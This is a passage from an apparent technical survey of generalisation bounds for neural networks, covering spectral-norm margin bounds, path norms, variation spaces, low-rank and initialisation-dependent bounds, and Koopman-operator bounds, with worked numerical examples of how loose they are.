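Dudley's entropy integral turns covering numbers into Rademacher complexity. The complexity of a finite class grows only with the square root of the logarithm of its size. One therefore approximates each function in stages, first by a coarse cover and then by finer ones, and pays at each stage only for the small correction. For any α > 0,

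Rad ≤ 4α/√n + (12/n) ∫ from α to √n of √(ln N(ε)) dε.

Because √(ln N(ε)) is proportional to 1/ε, the integral adds only a factor of order ln n. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin γ > 0 then satisfy

P(error) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln m/(γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

R = s₁s₂⋯s_L · (Σⱼ (bⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3))^(3/2),

where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for any number of classes without an explicit penalty for it. It assumes activations that are zero at zero and never stretch distances, as relu does, though activations that do stretch them only add their stretch factors to the product. One may also measure bⱼ as the distance from a reference matrix that one chooses before seeing the data, such as the initial weights, or the identity for a residual network. Small movement during training then helps, but the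 product of the full spectral norms remains. A similar bound with a PAC-Bayes proof never improves on this one, as Bartlett and colleagues show.

### AlexNet on true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and again with random ones. They used no regularisation or normalisation, and trained with plain stochastic gradient descent at a step size of 0.01 throughout, so that differences between runs would come from the data.

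The product of the spectral norms and the generalisation gap were both larger for random labels, and within each run they moved together. The sum of squared weights did not track the gap in this way. But the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, so on its own it would wrongly predict ever worse generalisation. Dividing the product by the margins removed this growth, because the margins grew too.

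They also compared the distributions of the margins over the training set. The raw margins of the two networks looked similar. After division by R‖X‖/n, the margins for the random labels were clearly smaller, and the theorem gives a worse guarantee when they are smaller. The same normalisation ranked other tasks sensibly:

- MNIST, on which many methods reach about 1% test error, had much larger normalised margins than CIFAR-10.
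- MNIST with random labels had slightly smaller ones than CIFAR-10 with random labels.
- CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes instead of ten, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The network's test error on it was indeed large.

Weight decay barely changed the margins, which agrees with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that it has little effect on test error.

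So the bound separates true labels from random ones, which no bound based only on the architecture can do. The evidence shows how the bound varies but not how large it is, because the comparison drops the logarithmic factors and rescales the curves to fit on one plot. It also comes from only one architecture. Eight years later, Ledent and colleagues still described bounds of this kind as largely vacuous, "by large margins".

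### How large the number is

A hypothetical five-layer network is trained on n = 60,000 inputs of length 1, with a margin of 10. Each weight matrix has spectral norm 2 and a (2,1)-norm 160 times as large. This is not an extreme choice, since a 320 by 320 matrix of independent Gaussian entries has about the same ratio.

The product of the spectral norms is 2⁵ = 32. The correction factor is (5 × 160^(2/3))^(3/2) = 5^(3/2) × 160 ≈ 1,789, so R is about 57,000. Since ‖X‖ = √60,000 ≈ 245, the leading term is

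245 × 57,000 / (10 × 60,000) ≈ 23.

This is already vacuous, even without the constants and logarithms. For norm limits fixed in advance, the paper's explicit factor is 72 ln(2m) ln n, which is about 5,100 at m = 320 and raises the bound to about 120,000. If the norms stayed the same, the leading term alone would fall to 1 only at 33 million examples, but in real training the norms tend to grow with n.

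The peeling bound is looser when constants are ignored but tighter when they are included. If all neurons in a layer have weight vectors of equal length, each matrix has a Frobenius norm of 17.9, and the product over five layers is 1.8 million. The bound's leading term is then about 1,700 without constants and about 5,400 with them. The comparison is rough because Golowich and colleagues state their theorem for a single output.

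The correction factor also depends on depth, and is at least L^(3/2) because the ratio bⱼ/sⱼ is never below 1. Golowich and colleagues point out that this makes the spectral bound trivial once L reaches about n^(1/3), even if the margin and the product of spectral norms are both 1. For n = 60,000, that is about 39 layers.

### Why norms alone can't do much better

The proofs may account for some of this looseness, but not all of it. A ReLU network can represent a linear function. Bartlett and colleagues use this to show that, for any training inputs, the class of networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r has a Rademacher complexity of at least c·r‖X‖/n, for some constant c > 0. Any bound for this class must therefore contain the product of the norms. In the invented example, r‖X‖/(γn) is only 0.013, and the upper bound is this value multiplied by the whole correction factor of 1,789.

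Golowich and colleagues narrow the gap. For suitable data and a suitable loss, they prove that networks with limited spectral norms have a complexity of at least order

√m · s₁⋯s_L / (γ√n).

The extra √m raises the lower bound from 0.013 to about 0.23, within a factor of 100 of the upper bound. It also shows that spectral norms alone can't give a width-independent bound. For networks deeper than one layer, the construction needs an activation that mixes coordinates, so it doesn't prove this for ReLU. With Frobenius norms, the √m disappears, and the lower bound matches the upper bounds in its dependence on the norms.

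The spectral norms still give an upper bound that does not depend on width. The network can stretch distances by at most s₁⋯s_L, so it is enough to cover all functions with that property. The complexity of that class shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for n examples in d dimensions. For MNIST, with d = 784 pixels and n = 60,000 training examples, n^(−1/d) is about 0.986.

Neyshabur and colleagues show that a deep network with modest norms can memorise. Their network fits any labelling of k corners of a cube with one hidden neuron for each corner, and the product of its layers' Frobenius norms is about k, up to a logarithmic factor. The layers can share this product equally, so 20 layers with a Frobenius norm of 2 each, whose product is about a million, can memorise tens of thousands of arbitrary labels. The exponential dependence on depth is therefore a property of the class of networks.

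Limiting only the length of each neuron's weight vector is worse still. In a network with at least three layers, replacing a neuron with the average of N copies doesn't change the function, but the vector of averaging weights, each 1/N, has a length of only 1/√N. The product of the limits can therefore become arbitrarily small while the network still fits any labels. Limiting the sum of each neuron's absolute weights prevents this, because the averaging weights always sum to 1, and is equivalent to limiting a path norm.

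These results concern whole classes of networks, so they don't rule out a small bound for the network that training produces. But such a bound must use something besides the norms of the network's weight matrices.

### Measuring the stretching on the training data

The product of spectral norms covers the worst case, in which every layer stretches its input as much as it can. Real inputs rarely line up with the most stretched direction of every layer, and relus set part of each signal to zero. The stretching at a particular input is the norm of a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one layer's output with respect to an earlier layer's. Measured at the training examples, this norm is usually much smaller than the product.

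Such a measurement depends on the data, whereas the theorems need a class that is fixed beforehand. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, solve this by changing the loss. They choose limits for the size of each hidden layer and for the Jacobian between every pair of layers, and define

augmented loss = 1 + (loss − 1) × (product of soft indicators).

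Each indicator is 1 while its quantity stays below the limit, and falls to 0 as the quantity reaches twice the limit. The augmented loss is never below the original loss, so any bound on it also covers the original. The two losses are equal wherever all the limits hold, so if the limits hold on the whole training set, the training loss doesn't change. The augmented loss is a constant 1 wherever the Jacobians are too large, so it varies only on inputs where the network doesn't stretch the signal very much.

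Limiting the Jacobians between all pairs of layers controls both the loss and the indicators, which are themselves functions of the hidden layers. Limiting only the derivatives of the loss with respect to each layer would fail, because the indicators could still change abruptly.

Let J ≥ 1 be the largest such Jacobian norm on the training data and t ≥ 1 the largest norm of an input or hidden layer. Let cⱼ be the sum of the absolute weights in layer j. For a network that fits its training data with margin γ, the simplified version of the theorem bounds the test error by

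Õ( [ (J/γ + L³J²) t (1 + Σⱼ bⱼ^(2/3))^(3/2) + L²J (1 + Σⱼ cⱼ^(2/3))^(3/2) ] / √n ),

plus a confidence term. There is no product over layers, and the depth enters only as a polynomial. The price is the assumption of smooth activations, which excludes relu. An earlier PAC-Bayes bound by Nagarajan and Kolter does cover relu and also avoids the product, but it requires the inputs of the relus to stay away from zero, and in practice they don't.

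For the invented network with Gaussian weights, this expression is about 7,000 even if J and t have their smallest possible value of 1. The spectral bound's leading term was 23, so the repair gives a looser bound at five layers. At 20 layers the spectral term is about 6 million and Wei and Ma's is about 1.6 million, so the repair helps only in deep networks, where both values are too large to be useful guarantees. Wei and Ma's full theorem has a separate term for each Jacobian and is tighter than this simplified form.

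The measured quantities seem relevant to generalisation. Wei and Ma trained a 16-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation, which is known to improve test accuracy. They multiplied the layer norm by the Jacobian norm, divided by the margin, and summed over three blocks of the network. The largest values of this sum on the training set were far higher without batch normalisation. Penalising the Jacobians during training also improved test performance.

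### Weights of low rank

Ledent and colleagues exploit a different property, namely that the weight matrices and activations of deep networks trained by gradient methods tend to have low rank. For networks without activation functions there is an exact reason. If one writes a matrix A as a product of L factors and minimises the sum of their squared Frobenius norms, the minimum is

L · Σᵢ σᵢ(A)^(2/L),

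where σᵢ(A) are the singular values of A. With L = 2 this is twice the sum of the singular values. With L = 20 the exponent is 0.1, and a singular value of 0.01 already counts for 0.63, almost as much as a singular value of 1. The sum is then close to a count of the non-zero singular values, which is the rank. So weight decay in a deep linear network amounts to a penalty on rank. Something similar holds with activations under specific conditions.

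The bound of Ledent and colleagues depends on Σᵢ σᵢ(Wⱼ)^p for each layer, with an exponent p that one may choose separately for every layer after training. The product of spectral norms enters with the power p/(p + 2) instead of 1. As p goes to 0 this power vanishes, so the norms survive only in logarithms, and the bound is of order

√(L² m r / n)

for matrices of rank r. This is close to counting parameters, since a matrix of rank r and width m has about 2mr free parameters. An earlier bound for low-rank networks kept the full product of spectral norms and added a factor C^L, where C is at least 11 by Ledent and colleagues' estimate. For five layers that factor alone is 161,000.

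For the invented network, the sum inside the root gives √(2L²mr/n) before logarithms. This is 9.2 if the matrices have full rank, compared with 6.5 from parameter counting and 23 from the spectral bound. It falls to 1.6 at rank 10 and below 1 at rank 3. The bound is therefore informative only if the weights have very low rank, and logarithmic factors mean the rank must be lower still. The result shows how low rank could help generalisation, but it assumes the low rank without explaining it.

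### A kernel for every layer

Another way to avoid paying for the width is to ask how many neurons a layer really needs. Suzuki (2017), in *Fast learning rate of deep learning via a kernel perspective*, answers this with kernels, but not with the fixed tangent kernel of a network at initialisation. He assumes that the target function is itself a deep network, possibly of infinite width, and gives each of its layers a kernel:

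k_ℓ(x, x′) = average over the neurons of layer ℓ of (activation at x) × (activation at x′).

Each kernel describes the features of the target network, so the limits on fixed kernels with no preferred direction don't apply.

The eigenvalues μⱼ of k_ℓ determine its effective dimension N_ℓ(λ), the same soft count of eigenvalues above λ as in kernel ridge regression. Suzuki proves that, for any δ between 0 and 1, a layer with at least 5N_ℓ(λ) ln(32N_ℓ(λ)/δ) neurons can replace the infinite layer with an error of order √λ. A δ closer to 1 allows fewer neurons but larger weights. If the eigenvalues decay fast, a narrow layer is enough, and the decay replaces the width used in parameter counting.

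The squared error of the best-fitting finite network then has two parts. One is the approximation error, roughly the sum of the λ's, and the other is the number of weights divided by n. Smaller λ's require wider layers, so the parts pull in opposite directions. If μⱼ falls like j^(−1/s) in every layer, for some s between 0 and 1, the best balance gives a squared error of order

n^(−1/(1+2s)) ln n.

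For a network with one hidden layer the exponent is −1/(1 + s), which gives the best possible rate for kernel ridge regression. Deeper networks have a worse exponent because the training data must determine a full matrix between two hidden layers, and both of its dimensions grow with n. With s = 1/2 and n = 10,000, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the rates are 0.0022 for one hidden layer and 0.01 for deeper networks. The deep rate is faster than 1/√n only if s is below 1/2.

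The constants are too large for this to help at ordinary sample sizes. For μⱼ = j^(−2) and λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 15, and the theorem then requires about 520 neurons per layer, even with δ = 1/2. The matrix between two such layers has about 270,000 weights, 27 times the sample size n = 10,000, so the bound is vacuous.

The theorem also covers only regression with Gaussian noise and the exact minimiser of the training error under norm limits, which gradient descent may not find. It requires scale-invariant activations such as ReLU, a condition that *Fast generalization error bound of deep learning without scale invariance of activation functions* (2019) removes. The bound still contains a power of R, the norm limit on each layer, and the exponent grows with depth. The kernels depend on the unknown target, but Suzuki notes that the effective dimensions can be estimated from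 the activations of a trained network, and he suggests using them to choose the network's width.

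## Shallow networks in function spaces larger than an RKHS

Many different settings of the weights give the same function, so a bound based on weight norms can be large for a simple function if the weights represent it inefficiently. For networks with one hidden layer, theorists can instead use a norm on the function itself, defined without fixing the width. One choice of norm gives an RKHS, which in general does not contain even a single ReLU neuron. Another choice gives a larger space in which a single neuron has a small norm, and the resulting generalisation bound still shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

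### A network as a measure over neurons

Let φ_v(x) = max(0, v·x) be the neuron whose input weights form a vector v of length 1, and suppose that every input has length at most 1. (An extra constant coordinate in x takes care of biases.) A two-layer network of any width, including infinite width, is an integral

f(x) = ∫ φ_v(x) dμ(v),

where μ is a signed measure on the unit sphere, which spreads positive and negative weight over the possible neurons. An ordinary network Σⱼ ηⱼφ_vⱼ puts a lump of weight ηⱼ at each of its m neurons.

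*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares two norms for such functions. The variation norm is the smallest total absolute weight of any measure μ that represents f. For the ordinary network it is at most |η₁| + … + |η_m|. The functions with a finite variation norm form the variation space, also called the Barron space.

The other norm starts from a fixed probability distribution τ over the sphere, such as the uniform one, and admits only measures with a density p relative to τ. It is the smallest possible value of √(∫ p² dτ). The functions for which it is finite form an RKHS with kernel

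k(x, x′) = ∫ φ_v(x) φ_v(x′) dτ(v).

This is the kernel of a wide network whose input weights stay at their random initial values while the output weights are trained. By Jensen's inequality, the variation norm is never larger than the RKHS norm, so the RKHS lies inside the variation space.

A single neuron has variation norm at most 1, but Bach notes that it is in general outside the RKHS. To describe the neuron with a density p, we have to spread its weight over a patch of the sphere. If the patch covers a share ε of the sphere, the density there is 1/ε. Then ∫|p| dτ is 1 for every ε, but √(∫ p² dτ) is 1/√ε, which grows without limit as the patch shrinks. In 100 dimensions, the directions within 0.1 radians of a given one make up less than 10⁻⁹⁹ of the sphere, so spreading the weight over them makes √(∫ p² dτ) larger than 10⁴⁹. A different density might approximate the neuron with a smaller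 value.

A larger RKHS norm doesn't always give a worse bound. The linear function v·x is the difference of two neurons, so its variation norm is at most 2, whereas its RKHS norm for uniform τ is 2√d, or 20 at d = 100. But the trace bound multiplies the RKHS norm by √k(x, x), and k(x, x) is only 1/(2d) for inputs of length 1. The resulting complexity is √2/√n in every dimension, slightly better than the variation space achieves below. The variation space has the advantage for functions that need a few particular neurons.

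### Why the larger space keeps the 1/√n rate

The functions with variation norm at most B are the weighted averages of the functions Bφ_v and −Bφ_v, together with their limits. In other words, they form a convex hull. For fixed signs σᵢ, the correlation (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) is linear in f, and a linear function on a convex hull can't exceed its largest value at the corners. The best function in the whole ball therefore does no better than one neuron:

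sup over f of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) = B · max over v of |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢφ_v(xᵢ)|.

Adding uniform limits to a function class leaves its empirical Rademacher complexity unchanged, a fact that *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) also uses for deeper networks.

By the peeling step that removes one ReLU layer from a deep network, the average of this maximum over the random signs is at most 2/√n. Hence

Rad(F) ≤ 2B/√n.

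Neither the width nor the input dimension appears.

The variation ball of radius B is also the union of the RKHS balls of radius B over all probability distributions ρ, and this description connects it to feature learning. If μ is the best measure for f, with total weight B, and ρ is the probability distribution proportional to |μ|, then μ has density +B or −B everywhere relative to ρ, so f has norm B in the RKHS that belongs to ρ. For any one of these kernels, k(x, x) is at most 1 and the trace bound is at most B/√n. Choosing the kernel after seeing the labels therefore raises the bound to at most 2B/√n.

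Andrew Barron's 1993 condition restricts a function's Fourier transform and also gives a complexity of order 1/√n. *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space* (2026) weakens the condition and obtains an even larger space with the same rate. Spaces built by averaging simple functions can therefore be very large and still have low complexity, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a space is to learn from.

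### Targets that depend on a few directions

If a target depends on x only through s directions, the measure μ can put all its mass on neurons whose weight vectors lie in the span of those directions. The variation norm needed to approximate the target then depends on s instead of d. The RKHS norm brings no such benefit because a density relative to a fixed τ can't concentrate in this way. Bach derives the following bounds on the excess risk over the best predictor of each type, for a learner that minimises the empirical risk under a constraint on the variation norm. The last column ignores logarithms.

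| Type of predictor | Excess risk, up to constants | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | √d · n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Network with k neurons | k√d · n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Sum of k functions of one direction each | k√d · n^(−1/4) ln n | 16 times |
| Any function of s = 2 directions | √d · n^(−1/5) ln n | 32 times |
| No structure, d = 100 | n^(−1/103) ln n | 10³¹ times |

The same method covers every row, so the learner doesn't need to know which one applies. If the input weights are measured by the sum of their absolute values instead of their Euclidean length, the number of input variables can grow exponentially with n, provided that only a few of them matter.

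These rates are worst-case bounds with unspecified constants, and they are far too loose to give useful guarantees. For a function of two directions with d = 100 and n = 50,000, the expression in the table is about 12 when the constant is 1. The rates do explain how the same network can avoid the curse of dimensionality on one target function but not on another.

### The search for the best neuron

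Learning in the RKHS amounts to solving a linear system with the kernel matrix. In the variation space, the natural method is the conditional gradient or Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which adds neurons one at a time. Each step finds the neuron that correlates best with the direction in which the loss falls, and moves the current function a little way towards it. After t steps the function has at most t neurons, and for squared loss its excess error relative to functions of variation norm at most B is at most of order B²/t. Approximating such a function to a root-mean-square error of ε therefore takes only about (B/ε)² neurons, whatever the dimension.

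The difficulty is the search inside each step, which asks for

max over v of |Σᵢ gᵢφ_v(xᵢ)|

for some numbers gᵢ. (With random signs for gᵢ, this is the maximum that defines the Rademacher complexity.) Suppose that the neurons are thresholds, which output 1 if v·x > 0 and 0 otherwise, and that half of the gᵢ are +1 and half are −1. The sum then equals (n/2)(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of the linear classifier v on the labels gᵢ. Finding the best neuron is the same as finding the best linear classifier for arbitrary labels. Bach cites a proof that it is NP-hard even to tell whether some linear classifier is nearly perfect or all of them are nearly as bad as guessing. No efficient algorithm can therefore come within a constant factor of the best neuron in every case, unless P = NP. The same holds for ReLU.

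The easier convex versions of the search that Bach found run in polynomial time but need a number of examples exponential in d. He left open whether an efficient method that needs only modest data exists. The hardness concerns worst-case data. The result on multi-index models by Zhang, Wang and colleagues gives polynomial time for Gaussian inputs and polynomial targets, but it relies on properties of the distribution that worst-case data may lack.

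The generalisation bound itself is unaffected. Whatever network gradient descent finds, we only need an upper limit on its variation norm.

### The path norm

For ReLU networks such a limit is easy to compute. ReLU is homogeneous, meaning that max(0, cu) = c·max(0, u) for c ≥ 0, so we can move the length of a neuron's input weights to its output weight:

a·max(0, w·x) = a‖w‖ · max(0, (w/‖w‖)·x).

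The variation norm of a network is therefore at most its path norm

P = Σⱼ |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ‖.

With margin γ, the complexity term of the margin bound becomes 4P/(γ√n).

Weight decay also controls the path norm. For each neuron, aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖² is at least 2|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, and multiplying wⱼ by a suitable positive constant while dividing aⱼ by it makes the two sides equal without changing the function. Minimising the sum of squared weights is therefore the same as minimising twice the path norm.

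The bound is far from sharp for the four-neuron network that computes the label |x₁| − |x₂|, which Wei and colleagues used to separate networks from their kernels. The network has path norm 4 and margin 1, and its inputs have length √(d − 1), so the complexity term is 16√((d − 1)/n). At d = 100 this term drops below ½, the error rate of guessing, only once n exceeds about 101,000. The NTK machine provably needs on the order of d², or 10,000, examples, so the bound can guarantee that the network beats guessing only at sample sizes where the kernel is no longer proven to do worse. The sample size the bound requires grows linearly in d, compared with d² for the kernel, but it is the smaller of the two only when d is above about 1,000.

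### Solutions with no more neurons than examples

A kernel machine that minimises a loss plus a norm penalty is always a combination of the n functions k(·, xᵢ). Parhi and Nowak (2020), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, prove a counterpart for networks. They don't assume a network at all. They search over a space of functions on d-dimensional space and penalise the size of

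(second derivative in t) of (filtered Radon transform of f),

where the Radon transform integrates f over every hyperplane w·x = t. In one dimension the penalty is the total change of slope, ∫|f″|. A ReLU neuron has all its change of slope at its crease, so it contributes a single lump of weight |a|‖w‖, and the penalty on a finite network essentially adds up the path norm.

If the data-fitting term is strictly convex and grows without limit, and the data determine every affine function, then some minimiser has the form

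f(x) = Σₖ aₖ max(0, wₖ·x − bₖ) + (an affine function)

with at most n − d − 1 neurons. A network of width n, trained to a global minimum with the matching penalty, solves the problem over the whole infinite-dimensional space. Additional width cannot improve the result.

Bach had already shown that n neurons suffice when the set of neurons is compact. Here the offsets b range over the whole real line, and most of the proof goes into showing that a minimiser exists. Unlike its kernel counterpart, the theorem doesn't identify the n functions to combine, and finding them is the hard search described above. It also doesn't guarantee that the minimiser is unique or that gradient descent reaches it. For classification, Parhi and Nowak show that the penalty bounds the Rademacher complexity, so the norm that selects sparse networks also gives a generalisation bound for them.

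These are Banach spaces, which have a norm but no inner product. Those in which evaluation at a point is continuous are called reproducing kernel Banach spaces. *Understanding neural networks with reproducing kernel Banach spaces* (2021) proves a representer theorem for a broad family of them, and *Neural reproducing kernel Banach spaces and representer theorems for deep networks* (2024) extends the approach to deep networks.

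### Function spaces for deeper networks

The union of RKHSs suggests how to add layers. Chen (2023), in *Neural Hilbert Ladders*, starts with the linear functions as the first space H₁. A probability distribution μ₁ over functions h in H₁ defines a kernel

κ(x, x′) = average over h of max(0, h(x)) · max(0, h(x′)),

and the RKHS of this kernel is H₂. A distribution over H₂ gives H₃ in the same way, and so on up to H_L. The complexity of f is its norm in the last space times a cost for each rung, minimised over all ladders that lead to f. With L = 2 it equals the variation norm.

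For ReLU networks, the Rademacher complexity of the functions with ladder complexity at most M satisfies the √L bound of Golowich and colleagues, with M replacing the product of Frobenius norms. For a given finite network, the computable upper bound on ladder complexity is a product of layer norms that include powers of the width. These powers cancel when the product is written in terms of the network's actual weights, leaving the product of Frobenius norms, so the guarantee for a single trained network doesn't change. The advantage is that ladder complexity is a property of the function, so it may be far smaller than the product of norms for any particular set of weights, though nobody has an efficient way to compute it.

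Depth enlarges these spaces. The pyramid-shaped function max(0, 1 − Σⱼ|xⱼ|) belongs to the three-layer space, but no two-layer network represents it with a finite norm, even at infinite width. For a bump that equals 1 near the origin and falls linearly to 0 at distance 1, the two-layer complexity grows exponentially in d, while the three-layer complexity grows more slowly than d. By contrast, the RKHSs of fully connected NTKs are the same at every depth.

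E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach Spaces Associated with Multi-Layer ReLU Networks*, had used a path norm to build deep spaces whose unit ball has low Rademacher complexity. Their representation is a tree in which neurons don't share inputs. By Chen's count, approximating a function to squared error ε takes more than about (L/ε)ᴸ parameters in the tree and about L⁵/ε⁴ in the ladder. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ for the tree and 10⁹ for the ladder.

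Chen also shows that training a very wide network, with outputs scaled by 1/m so that features can change, alters every level of the ladder. That result assumes a differentiable activation, while the generalisation bound assumes a homogeneous one. Only linear activations satisfy both assumptions, so the two theorems together don't yet give a generalisation guarantee for a trained nonlinear network.

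*Reproducing Kernel Banach Space Models for Neural Networks* (Shilton, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) covers far more architectures. Its models are exact for feedforward networks of any width, depth and wiring, including residual networks and transformers, if the activations have finite energy and the weights have finite spectral norm. It follows an earlier attempt to describe finite networks exactly, *Novel Kernel Models and Exact Representor Theory for Neural Networks* (2024). The general bound on the Rademacher complexity doesn't depend on width but grows exponentially with depth. For fully connected ReLU networks this is worse than the √L dependence, although the product of norms in the √L bound can also grow exponentially. A second bound depends on neither width nor depth, but it requires weights and biases below a threshold, so its usefulness depends on whether trained networks stay below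 that threshold.

### Measuring the path norm from the initial weights

The path norm of a wide network is large before training begins. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore measure how far each neuron has moved from its initial weights wⱼ⁰:

P₀ = Σⱼ |aⱼ|·‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖.

Earlier bounds of this type used the product of Frobenius norms ‖W − W⁰‖·‖a‖, which is at least P₀. If every |aⱼ| is 1/√m and only one neuron moves, the product is √m times P₀, a factor of 512 at m = 2¹⁸. If all neurons instead move equally far, the two are equal, and with ‖a‖ = 1 they equal ‖W − W⁰‖, the distance used in the NTK bound. Unlike that bound, Lei and Xie's theorem doesn't need the kernel to stay fixed.

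The proof can't use homogeneity, because doubling w − w⁰ doesn't double the difference max(0, w·x) − max(0, w⁰·x). It proceeds in four steps:

1. Split off the network with its initial input weights. Only the output weights vary there, so Cauchy–Schwarz bounds this part.
2. For every neuron that has moved further than a small threshold, divide the difference by the distance moved. The factors |aⱼ|‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ come out of the sum and add up to at most P₀.
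3. Sort the possible distances into shells, each twice as far out as the last. Within one shell the divisor varies by at most a factor of 2, so the contraction lemma applies. The number of shells grows only logarithmically, and taking the maximum over all shells and neurons adds a term of order √(ln m).
4. Bound the neurons below the threshold directly, without dividing. With the right threshold they add only a constant multiple of P₀.

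Step 3 is also called peeling, though it strips off distances, not layers. For one output and ReLU the result is

Rad(F) ≤ (A/n) √(Σⱼ Σᵢ max(0, wⱼ⁰·xᵢ)²) + (P₀/n) ((2 + √5)‖X‖ + c_m √λ),

where A is the limit on ‖a‖, P₀ now stands for its largest value in the class, ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared input lengths, λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, and c_m is of order √(ln m). The full theorem allows any activation with bounded slope and several outputs.

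The first term comes from the random initial features. Lei and Xie say that it doesn't grow with the width under Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that scales random weights to the size of the layer. This is true if the input weights have variance 2/m, but under the scheme's other common form, which uses 2/d, the term grows like √m.

A lower bound limits how much anyone can improve on this. Take the neuron with the smallest initial weights, of length r₀, and set all the other output weights to zero. The class still contains A·max(0, w·x) for every w of length up to R − r₀, where R is the allowed distance ‖W − W⁰‖. Since u = max(0, u) − max(0, −u), this one-neuron class is at least half as complex as the corresponding linear functions. Lei and Xie conclude that Rad(F) is at least

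(R − r₀)A‖X‖/(4√2 n) + (A/(2√2 n)) √(Σⱼ Σᵢ max(0, wⱼ⁰·xᵢ)²).

The largest P₀ in the class is R·A, so the two bounds agree up to constants and the logarithmic term when R is well above r₀. The constants in front of ‖X‖ differ by a factor of 24. Because the match is for the class defined by Frobenius norms, it doesn't show that the bound is tight for networks whose P₀ is far below R·A, the networks the theorem is meant for.

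### Bounds below 1 at a width of 262,144

Lei and Xie trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell ones from sevens on MNIST (n = 13,007) and airplanes from automobiles on CIFAR-10 (n = 10,000). They scaled every input to length 1 and used widths from 2⁶ to 2¹⁸ on MNIST and from 2⁶ to 2¹⁷ on CIFAR-10. The widest network has about 270 million weights. Training stopped when the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

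The values they compare include every constant, the logarithmic factors, the confidence term and the cost of a union bound over the norms. Theirs was the only bound in the comparison that stayed below 1 in every setting, and it hardly depended on the width. P₀ was much smaller than the ordinary path norm. The starting point matters so much because the ordinary path norm is already large at initialisation. By a rough calculation, with Gaussian output weights of variance 2/m, it is about 51 if the input weights have variance 2/m, and about 820 at the largest width if they have variance 2/d. The explicit path-norm bound for the MNIST task is then at least 1.8 in the first case and 29 in the second, before any training.

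Staying below 1 is a weak standard for a bound on a two-class problem. The bound limits the generalisation gap in a ramp loss with margin 1, so bounding the error rate also requires adding the training value of that loss. The bound also cannot become very small at this sample size. Even if no input weight moved, it would be at least 0.12 on MNIST at δ = 0.05, with 0.07 from rounding P₀ up in the union bound and 0.045 from the confidence term. With input weights of variance 2/d, the initial features would add about 0.68 at the largest width.

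The comparison leaves out the NTK formula of Arora and colleagues, which also stayed below 1 on two-class versions of both datasets. The experiments vary only the width and the dataset, so they don't test whether the bound shrinks as n grows or differs between true and random labels. The stopping rule also ends training before the networks fit the training data perfectly, the case that first made overparameterised networks puzzling. Lei and Xie name deeper and convolutional networks as the next step.

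## Treating layer composition as a linear operator

Bounds based on weight norms tend to favour matrices of low rank. Even an orthogonal matrix, which only rotates or reflects its input, has a large Frobenius norm if it is wide. But Goldblum and colleagues found in 2020 that networks with high-rank weights also generalise well, so low rank can't be the whole reason why networks generalise. To account for this, *Koopman-based generalization bound* (Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound that divides by the determinants of the weight matrices. The absolute value of a determinant is the product of the matrix's singular values, so many large singular values can make this bound smaller.

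### Networks as products of operators

A Koopman operator acts on functions instead of points. For a fixed map σ, it turns a function h into h composed with σ:

(K_σ h)(x) = h(σ(x)).

If σ(x) = x³, the operator K_σ turns cos x into cos(x³) and x² into x⁶. It turns their sum into cos(x³) + x⁶, the sum of the two results. So K_σ is linear even though σ is not.

Now take a network f(x) = v(W_L σ(⋯ σ(W₁x))), where v is a fixed final function such as a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. In operator form,

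f = K_{W₁} K_σ K_{W₂} K_σ ⋯ K_{W_L} v.

The operators act from right to left. The first turns v(z) into v(W_L z), the next turns this into v(W_L σ(z)), and the last gives f as a function of the input. The norm of f is at most the norm of v times the product of the operators' norms, so each layer contributes one factor.

The determinant appears when we measure functions by their L² norm, ‖h‖² = ∫ h(x)² dx. Doubling the input squeezes the graph of h to half its width, so ∫ h(2x)² dx = ½ ∫ h(x)² dx and the norm shrinks by a factor of √2. In d dimensions, an invertible matrix W multiplies volumes by |det W|, so composing h with W gives ‖K_W h‖ = ‖h‖/|det W|^(1/2). A bias shifts the function without changing its norm.

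The L² norm does not bound a function's value at a single point, since a tall, thin spike can have a tiny norm. Rademacher complexity depends on the function's values at the n training inputs, so controlling the L² norm is not enough for the argument.

### The first version, in Sobolev spaces

The 2023 bound uses Sobolev spaces of order s > d/2, which are RKHSs. If every layer has width d, then

Rad(F) ≤ (κ‖v‖/√n) · Πⱼ max(1, ‖Wⱼ‖ˢ)/|det Wⱼ|^(1/2) · (norms of the K_σ),

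where ‖Wⱼ‖ is the spectral norm, κ² bounds k(x, x), and the product takes its largest value in the class. An orthogonal matrix contributes a factor of exactly 1 at any width.

The factor in the Koopman bound grows quickly when the singular values differ. A 100 by 100 matrix with 50 singular values of 1 and 50 of ½ has a Frobenius norm of 7.9, but its factor is 2²⁵, or about 34 million. For a 320 by 320 Gaussian matrix with spectral norm 2, the factor is about 10⁸³. Hashimoto and colleagues present their bound as a complement to the norm bounds, and show how to use it for the lower layers and a norm bound for the upper ones. When they trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio of largest to smallest singular value tended to fall in the second layer and rise in the third and fourth, which fits this division.

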